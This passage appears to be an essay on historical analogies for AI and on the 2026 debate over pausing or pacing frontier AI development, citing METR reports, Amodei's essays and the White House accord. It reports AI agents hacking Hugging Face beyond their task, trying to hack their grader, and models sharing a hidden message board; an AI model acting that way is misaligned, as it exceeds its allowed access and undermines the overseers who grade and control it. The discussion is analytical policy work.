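*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for the first row. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean they think AI will be unimportant. They expect AI's effects to take decades because an invention has to pass through several stages, any of which can be slow. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

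Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of American factory machinery in 1899. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Owners who replaced only the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many had to build new factories first, and productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

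If AI follows the same path, faster progress in the laboratory will bring its benefits forward by less than accelerationists hope. A model that designs a drug a year sooner doesn't shorten the clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks come from using AI, not from developing it, so people needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities advance. This argument weakens the case for a pause and the case for speeding up laboratory research equally.

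One objection is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence emerges in a laboratory, largely cut off from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. That is a good reply about hospitals and courts, but it is less convincing about AI research, where the main obstacles are computing power and researchers' time.

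Some of their specific judgements now look less secure. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, which sounds too confident given the evidence from 2026. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. According to Scott Alexander, AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

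Narayanan and Kapoor say that a technical breakthrough shouldn't cast doubt on their theory, which is about how quickly AI's effects spread. Adoption is therefore a fairer test, and the results are mixed. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024) found that almost 40 percent of working-age American adults were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that much of this use was light, since AI was helping with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Programmers have since come to use AI much more heavily. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 47 percent of developers used AI tools every day, and Google's parent company said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code.

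The wider economy has changed much less. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observed in May that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. People have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, but its economic effects may still take as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Farming, industry and growth modes

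The economist Robin Hanson looked much further back. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found three long periods of steady growth, or *growth modes*. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the age of hunting, every 909 years in the age of farming, and every 6.3 years in the age of industry. (The actual world economy grows more slowly than this, because in Hanson's model the switch from farming to industry isn't complete.)

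Growth became about 246 times faster at the first transition and 144 times faster at the second. If another transition sped it up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

This forecast is based on two cases. The figures for ancient output are little more than guesses based on population, and the curve doesn't show that AI would cause the next transition. Hanson said that the pattern only "weakly" suggests another transition within a century. Still, the pattern is a useful warning against assuming that change is always gradual. An economist in 1700 who relied on several thousand years of farming would have had no reason to expect factories.

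The record also gives little support to people who want faster growth for the sake of those now alive. Skeletons show that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them. *Engels' Pause* (Robert Allen, 2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. The Industrial Revolution eventually made almost everyone richer, but many of the people who lived through it died before they saw much of the gain. A transition that took months instead of decades might be better for the people living through it, since they would live to see the end of it, or worse, since governments would have less time to respond.

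### Nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear technology appeals to people who think AI could cause a global disaster. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could change the balance of power. If the comparison holds, the most dangerous moment will come when a few governments have the technology and don't trust one another.

It also predicts that humanity can live with such a danger for a long time, though not that the danger is small. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. From that record, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 83 chance of an attack in the coming year and a 38 percent chance over the next fifty years. These figures assume that every year is equally dangerous, which the Cuban missile crisis shows is wrong, but they still show that 81 years without an attack are weak evidence that the danger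 is small.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that make it harder to control. Private companies build the leading AI systems, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. Anyone who steals a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb. The bomb's danger was clear after Hiroshima, but governments disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all.

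### A more capable species

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, because people are much better at getting what they want. Few people have wished gorillas harm, but farmers and miners wanted the land. Russell asks how humans could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

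Gorillas did not make humans and could not test them first, as companies can with AI. Natural selection also favoured humans who survived and multiplied, while companies try to train AI to follow instructions. These differences are important, but they help only if the training works, and thousands of years of breeding dogs for obedience have not stopped some dogs from biting people.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison for another reason. They think human power comes mainly from tools, including AI, rather than from biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. This was true in chess for a while, when a person with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think few other activities are like chess in this respect.

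Species under human rule have also had fates other than extinction. Dogs and cats have done well. Chickens have become extremely numerous, but most of them live badly. What happened to each species depended on what people wanted from it, and the comparison doesn't show what an AI would want from people.

### Features without a clear precedent

Some people think all four comparisons fail because AI combines features that no earlier technology had. It can act on its own, help build its successor and spread in days. Thompson says that cars changed the world too, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". A serious AI failure might also leave nobody able to try again.

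Some things people have made or released do act on their own. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit virus on an island when it escaped to the mainland, where it killed millions of rabbits and nobody could contain it. But a virus can't plan or notice that someone is trying to stop it.

AI systems can already carry out long plans, as METR's measurements of their time horizons show. François Chollet, a researcher quoted by Thompson, said that AI still couldn't do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision. That can be true even as AI takes over more and more of the tasks within a job. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

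Rapid spread has much clearer precedents. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, although it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Software with powerful new abilities could reach as many machines just as quickly. AI runs on networks and devices that people already own, whereas electricity needed new wires and generators.

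People have also taken at least one risk that might have left no chance to try again. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it couldn't, and the first test, in July 1945, proved them right. But American physicists miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. AI developers have no equivalent calculation of whether their technology could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

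So far, people have been able to learn from AI's failures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Optimists and pessimists differ most on whether a stronger system would also give a warning before a disaster.

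### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Machines have helped to make better machines for centuries. Around 1800, Henry Maudslay's lathes cut more accurate screws, which he and others used to build more accurate lathes. Engineers have long used computers to design chips for the next generation of computers. In both cases, people still had most of the ideas. The worry about AI is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

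The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the increase. On those figures, the pace would have risen by about 20 percent without AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

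The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Two other explanations are possible. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. That speed-up came with *reasoning models*, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of abilities have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Anthropic may have had its own doubling later.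 If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before the first, and nostalgebraist says they aren't.

The other evidence concerns *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November because he wants companies to use them when they agree on limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. On the usual scale, this means the probability that OpenAI's models gave to each correct piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

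AI need not be the cause of this jump. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the jump may come from two years of ordinary human research taking effect at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of abilities.

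Even if AI is behind most of the speed-up at Anthropic, it may be writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas. It is harder to tell whether each improvement will lead to a larger one. If each is half as large as the last, together they add up to only twice the first, but if each is 10 percent larger, they keep growing until something such as a shortage of chips stops them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the view that a lack of computing power makes extra research labour almost useless. But he thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and that runaway growth is "far from inevitable".

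AI's part in building its successor therefore has no clear precedent, but the evidence doesn't yet show that people have become unnecessary. The developers take that possibility seriously. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid" recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

### Does every new technology look unique?

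Many inventors have thought that their technology made past experience a poor guide to the future. In 1917 Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to "make further wars practically impossible". People said similar things about the telegraph. A sceptic can count how many such predictions failed and put the claims about AI in the same category.

But some people were right to call a technology of their time unprecedented. Before 1945, no weapon allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city, and generals who treated the atomic bomb as a larger ordinary bomb would have made a terrible mistake. A rule that nothing is ever new would have been wrong about nuclear weapons, and about farming and industry too.

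In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) gives a more careful version of the sceptical argument. He lists seven great upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that people eventually brought each of them under new rules and institutions. Humanity survived all seven, but whole societies did not. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage in 1492, which he says evolving states and markets absorbed. But the Aztec state fell to Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521, helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

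Makrehchi does not rule out a break with the past and proposes five tests for one: forecasts that suddenly fail, AI that improves itself without oversight, harm that grows faster than regulators can respond, computing power and data that are no longer scarce, and change that overwhelms labour markets within months. By late 2026 there are signs of the first, since OpenAI's progress in pretraining broke sharply from its earlier trend. The second has not clearly happened, because people still direct the research. On the fourth, Davidson still expects computing power to matter. The labour market had not been overwhelmed when Thompson wrote.

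People who reject every historical comparison must rely on theories about how superintelligence would behave, and nobody has tested those theories on a superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul" predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a fair criticism of people who claim to foresee a smooth path, but it also applies to the pessimists' theories.

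Many people who say AI is unprecedented also argue from precedent, as in the gorilla problem and the claim that more capable humans displaced their predecessors. They can reasonably say that these cases are closer to AI than electricity is, but they then have to defend that choice in detail, like everyone else.

### What research on analogies has found

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how such choices affect decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992). He used documents and interviews to reconstruct how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam in 1965. The officials often compared Vietnam with the Korean War, in which American troops had kept the communist North from taking over the South. Khong argues that the comparison shaped their view of what was at stake and how likely they were to succeed, and wasn't merely a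 way to sell a decision they had already made. The comparison also helps explain why they avoided invading North Vietnam, since invading North Korea had brought China into the Korean War.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues in 1964 that the comparison with Korea was wrong. South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced slow infiltration. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues had an answer for each of his points, and Khong uses the episode to show how people hold on to an analogy once they have used it to make sense of a situation. Psychologists have found the same habit in experiments, along with a tendency to choose comparisons based on surface similarities.

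Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which grew out of a course they taught to officials at Harvard. Before using a comparison, people should write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

One of Neustadt and May's examples is a comparison that made officials too cautious. In early 1976 an American soldier died of a form of swine flu, and health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. At a planning meeting in March, Russell Alexander, a public-health professor, asked what new information would make the group change its plan. The government went on to vaccinate more than 40 million Americans, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the programme that December after some people developed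 a paralysing illness. Neustadt and May recommend asking "Alexander's question" before every such decision.

Analogies can be useful even when the cases aren't very similar. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found three uses that don't depend on a close match. First, writers borrow concepts from that history, such as deterrence. One group adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage it. Second, writers draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, partly because it seemed to lock in the American lead, and a similar offer on AI might fail for the same reason. Third, writers cite it to show that serious governments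 once considered very ambitious ideas.

Hatz makes a good case that critics can't dismiss the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons just by listing differences. A difference can itself be useful to know, for example if an inspection system that worked for uranium would fail for software. But none of these uses yields a probability, and her review can't show that nuclear weapons are a better guide than electricity, because she included only works that engage with nuclear history. She suspects that AI is changing so fast that the best comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

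### AI and electricity compared point by point

Neustadt and May's method works well on the comparison with electricity.

| Point | Electricity around 1900 | AI in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Lighting, transport, factories | Programming, research, writing, customer service | Alike |
| Changes that users must make | New buildings and layouts | New procedures, skills and laws | Alike |
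| Delivery | New wires, generators and motors | Mostly existing networks and devices | Different |
| Value to the maker before anyone buys it | Little | A new model can help with the maker's own research | Different |
| Part in its own improvement | Powered the workshops | Writes code and runs experiments for the next model | Different in degree |
| Worst plausible accident | Fires and deaths in one place | Disputed | Unclear |

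Electricity is a reasonable guide to how long a bank or hospital will take to reorganise around AI, because the two technologies are alike in what happens after a customer buys them. They differ in what happens inside the companies that make them, so the history of electricity is little help in judging how fast AI will progress or how risky it is. The comparison is therefore weakest when people use it as evidence that a laboratory can safely hurry.

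Alexander's question is useful here too. Someone who favours the electricity comparison might agree to drop it if a company gained a large military or economic advantage from a model it had never sold. Someone who favours the comparison with species might agree to drop it if much more capable models kept accepting correction, even when they could resist and didn't know they were being tested.

### Splitting the question into parts

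Different historical comparisons can be used to study different questions about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the history of the internet to study how early design choices persist, and the records of the consumer products and energy industries to study how governments can check companies' safety claims. A forecaster can similarly draw on several comparisons to make numerical estimates.

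| Part of the question | Past cases | What happened | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will safety work finish on time? | More than 16,000 large projects | Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule | Nobody has agreed what finished work would look like |
| Will countries keep an agreement? | 224 studies of treaties | Most treaties outside trade and finance missed their aims; enforcement helped | The gain from cheating could be much larger |
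| Will companies judge their own products fairly? | Drug and device trials | Company-funded trials reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often | Many tests of AI have no agreed method |

The project figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), the treaty findings from Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), and the comparison of trials from Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017). All three records suggest that plans for a safe slowdown will go worse than the planners expect. They are just as discouraging for plans to race ahead and do the safety work at the last moment, because that work can also run late and the company doing it will still be judging its own product.

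Suppose a forecaster estimates from these records that an agreement to slow down has a 50 percent chance of lasting long enough, and that if it does, researchers have a 60 percent chance of finishing the planned safety work in time. The chance of both is 30 percent. The forecaster still needs to estimate the chance that the finished work would keep a superintelligence under control. The whole plan has a 3 percent chance of success if that estimate is 10 percent, and a 27 percent chance if it is 90 percent.

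History helps with the first two numbers but not with the last, because nobody has ever tried to control something more capable than people in nearly every way. Past inventions also don't show how far AI's self-improvement will go. Researchers can learn something about both from experiments on current systems, but they will have to judge how well those results carry over to stronger ones.

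## Does an urgent situation leave acceleration as the only option?

Experiments on current systems take time, and many accelerationists think the situation is too urgent to wait for the results. They conclude that acceleration is the only acceptable course.

Urgency alone doesn't make acceleration the only option. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13, about 200,000 miles from Earth, and the crew began to run short of power and water. The quickest way home was to turn round at once, but that meant firing the main engine, which the explosion might have damaged. Flight controllers chose a slower route round the Moon. The journey home took about three and a half days, and all three astronauts survived. The emergency ruled out continuing the mission, but it left more than one way to respond.

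Anyone who calls acceleration the only option has to show that every alternative would fail or turn out worse. One alternative is to wait a little and then launch, which would be better if what people learned by waiting outweighed the harm from the delay.

### The alternatives

| Alternative | What people would do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop developing more capable AI | Rivals carry on, or people lift the pause too early or never |
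| Pacing | Keep improving AI, but more slowly | Nobody can agree on a speed limit or check that others are obeying it |
| Faster work on defences | Speed up vaccines, air filters and secure software | Attackers, or an AI out of control, move faster than people can install the defences |
| Conditional slowdown | Go only as fast as rivals make necessary | The lead is too short, or nobody knows how long it is |

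Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the emphasis on defences in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's optimism, but he wants people to speed up the technologies that protect them more than the ones that can harm them. An air filter that removes viruses, for example, helps against both a natural pandemic and a bioweapon, and is useless as a weapon itself. But filters take years to install in millions of buildings, while software can spread in a day. Buterin's version of accelerationism also includes something close to a pause. In 2025 he added that if liability laws proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

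A conditional slowdown appeals to people who accept the race argument, but the United States leads by about three months, so it could gain very little time this way unless China slowed down too.

People can also combine these measures. They could work on defences during a pause, or offer rivals a joint slowdown and fall back on a conditional one if the rivals refused. An accelerationist therefore has to show that combinations of these measures are inadequate, as well as each measure alone.

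### Could slowing down backfire?

People who worry, as Bostrom does, that AI could advance suddenly after a pause usually attribute this risk to *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers haven't yet used for AI. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training runs doubles every year. Without a pause, developers would build a new model each year with twice as much computation as the last, and they would have a year to find its faults. If they paused for three years while chip factories kept working, their next model could use eight times as much computation as their last, and society would face one large jump instead of several smaller ones.

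Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, reply that using every available chip wouldn't keep progress gradual. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, as when humans overtook other animals too quickly for them to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could follow. There is plenty of room for greater efficiency, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million bodies. If developers need far more computing power to train an AI than to run it, they will also have a surplus of chips as soon as training ends.

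This reply shows that racing can't guarantee gradual progress. It doesn't show that an overhang is harmless, because a sudden breakthrough would be more dangerous if more idle chips were available to run it. Yudkowsky and Soares are more persuasive when they add that building AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. They also complain that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify hurrying, and then rushed to build far more hardware. His conduct was inconsistent with the argument, but that doesn't make it wrong to worry about an overhang.

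Governments could reduce the jump by ending a pause in stages, for example by limiting each new training run to twice the computation of the last. Pacing causes a smaller overhang because developers keep using new chips as they arrive.

Another objection is that the most careful developers would obey a pause and lose their lead to the least careful. This is a serious problem for a voluntary pause, but a law that bound every company in a country wouldn't change which of them was ahead. Even a voluntary halt might spread. Zvi Mowshowitz's August 2026 post *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks the danger is now so great that the leading laboratories are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If one of them stopped, Irving argues, the others would find it easier to stop. Mowshowitz didn't agree that things had reached that point, but he was much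 less sure of this than two weeks earlier.

A pause could also leak, as Bostrom warned, if development moved to less careful countries. Companies could get around it too, by designing models that fell just outside the legal definition of a frontier system. Whether a pause would still reduce the overall risk depends on how likely a leak is. Suppose that without a pause, careful developers finish first with a 20 percent risk of disaster. A pause that holds cuts this to 10 percent, but if it leaks, careless developers finish first with a 50 percent risk. If the chance of a leak is one in ten, the overall risk is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50, or 14 percent, which is still lower than 20. The pause increases the risk only if the chance of a leak is above 25 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an accelerationist who relies on this objection needs to argue that leaks are likely enough to outweigh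 the benefit of a pause that holds.

### What a year of waiting could teach

Suppose launching a superintelligence now carries a 20 percent chance of ruin. If success counts as 1 and ruin as 0, launching now has an expected value of 0.80. Waiting a year reduces the expected value by 2.5 percent, roughly the share of people who would die that year in Bostrom's timing model, but lets researchers find 60 percent of fatal flaws. The value of waiting depends on what people can do about the flaws they find.

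| Result of the year's research | Chance | Value if they can fix it | Value if they can only cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no fatal flaw | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Researchers find a fatal flaw | 12% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Researchers miss a fatal flaw | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| **Score, after subtracting 2.5%** | | **0.90** | **0.78** |

If researchers can fix the flaws they find, the chance of success rises to 92 percent. Adjusted for the delay, the value of waiting is 0.975 × 0.92, or about 0.90, which is clearly better than 0.80. Waiting would be worthwhile even if they found and fixed only a little over 10 percent of fatal flaws.

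The last column covers the case where a flaw can't be fixed, so people who find one never launch and live ordinary lives. Those lives are worth only 0.03 on this scale because 40 years is about 3 percent of the 1,400 years that Bostrom's superintelligence would provide. In this case, waiting scores 0.78, slightly less than launching at once. Even if better tests let researchers find every fatal flaw, cancelling the launch would save too little to make up for the delay.

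Real cases probably lie between these extremes. With the same numbers, waiting is better if researchers can fix about 15 percent or more of the fatal flaws they find. But if the people in charge would launch regardless of what the researchers found, waiting would only waste a year.

Counting future generations reverses the second result. A cancelled launch would then save the whole future of humanity without superintelligence, as well as 40 more years for people alive today. Suppose that future is worth half as much as one with superintelligence. A year's delay also loses much less value on this view, perhaps 0.1 percent, for the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity in the meantime. Waiting then scores about 0.86, against 0.80 for launching immediately. Waiting would still be slightly better even if a future without superintelligence were worth only 1 percent as much. So even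 if no flaw could ever be fixed, the case for launching immediately would depend on leaving out future people.

Some evidence suggests that a closer look would find real flaws. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack led to the discovery that for months OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. With more time to inspect the training, OpenAI might have found this before the attack. But it had months to notice and didn't, so extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for flaws.

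Mowshowitz's August post also quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who said that, as far as he knew, only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on the most critical alignment and control projects. Shavit warned that patching the latest fault can make a model usable for a while as the underlying problem grows. Researchers who did that during a pause might hide a flaw and believe they had fixed it.

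### The letter and Amodei's first essay

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI might start improving faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more people signed later. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

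The signers asked only for the means to slow AI development later. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed, said he and most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progressing much faster than it was at the time. On that interpretation, even people who want AI's benefits quickly could support pacing.

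Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause immediately, quoting their companies' own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause or delay new models if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures, and OpenAI and Meta had promised in 2025 to halt development under certain dangerous conditions. Having made these promises, the companies could not easily claim that stopping was never an option.

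On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to its growing role in AI research. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

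He proposed three steps, which countries and companies needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need government help, since competition law restricts some agreements between rivals.
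3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Amodei's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his call to slow AI development the same day, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman also promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call too, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

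### Rejection and the White House accord

Trump refused two days later, speaking to reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, instead accused Amodei of seeking regulations that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals, as Garekar reports. The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them, but either suspicion might be a good reason to read a particular bill carefully.

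Sacks treated slowing down as an option. He told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks called the fears "a panic".

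Sacks's position is consistent, but it leaves the competition problem unsolved. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, even though the added safety benefits everyone. Liability helps with harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as a hacked hospital. It is much weaker against a catastrophe whose damages exceed everything the company owns, and useless if no lawsuit is possible afterward.

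On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining access they weren't meant to have, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

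The accord adopted some of Amodei's first step but was not an agreement to slow down. Basu summarises its message as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord also mentioned possible future laws, so Amodei and Sacks could both sound satisfied. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

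### Is pacing enough?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He evidently thinks that one company can stop, but he objects to the consequences of stopping.

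Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The government could also block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In reply to Sacks, he said that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone can't ensure safety.

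The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proves determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

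Lifland and his colleagues also estimated how long Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. Even if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. Another of its voluntary steps, a six-week delay to a pretraining run, would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low.

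The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks a well-used year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland's group expects the work to take many years, far more than the American lead over China allows, and therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that good choices can make the risks very small.

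One weakness of Lifland's plan is that an American pause would use up a short lead during negotiations, and China could gain by prolonging them. He would have America resume development if the negotiations fail, but by then it might be behind. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states therefore applies to the initial American pause, but not to a joint slowdown that each side could verify.

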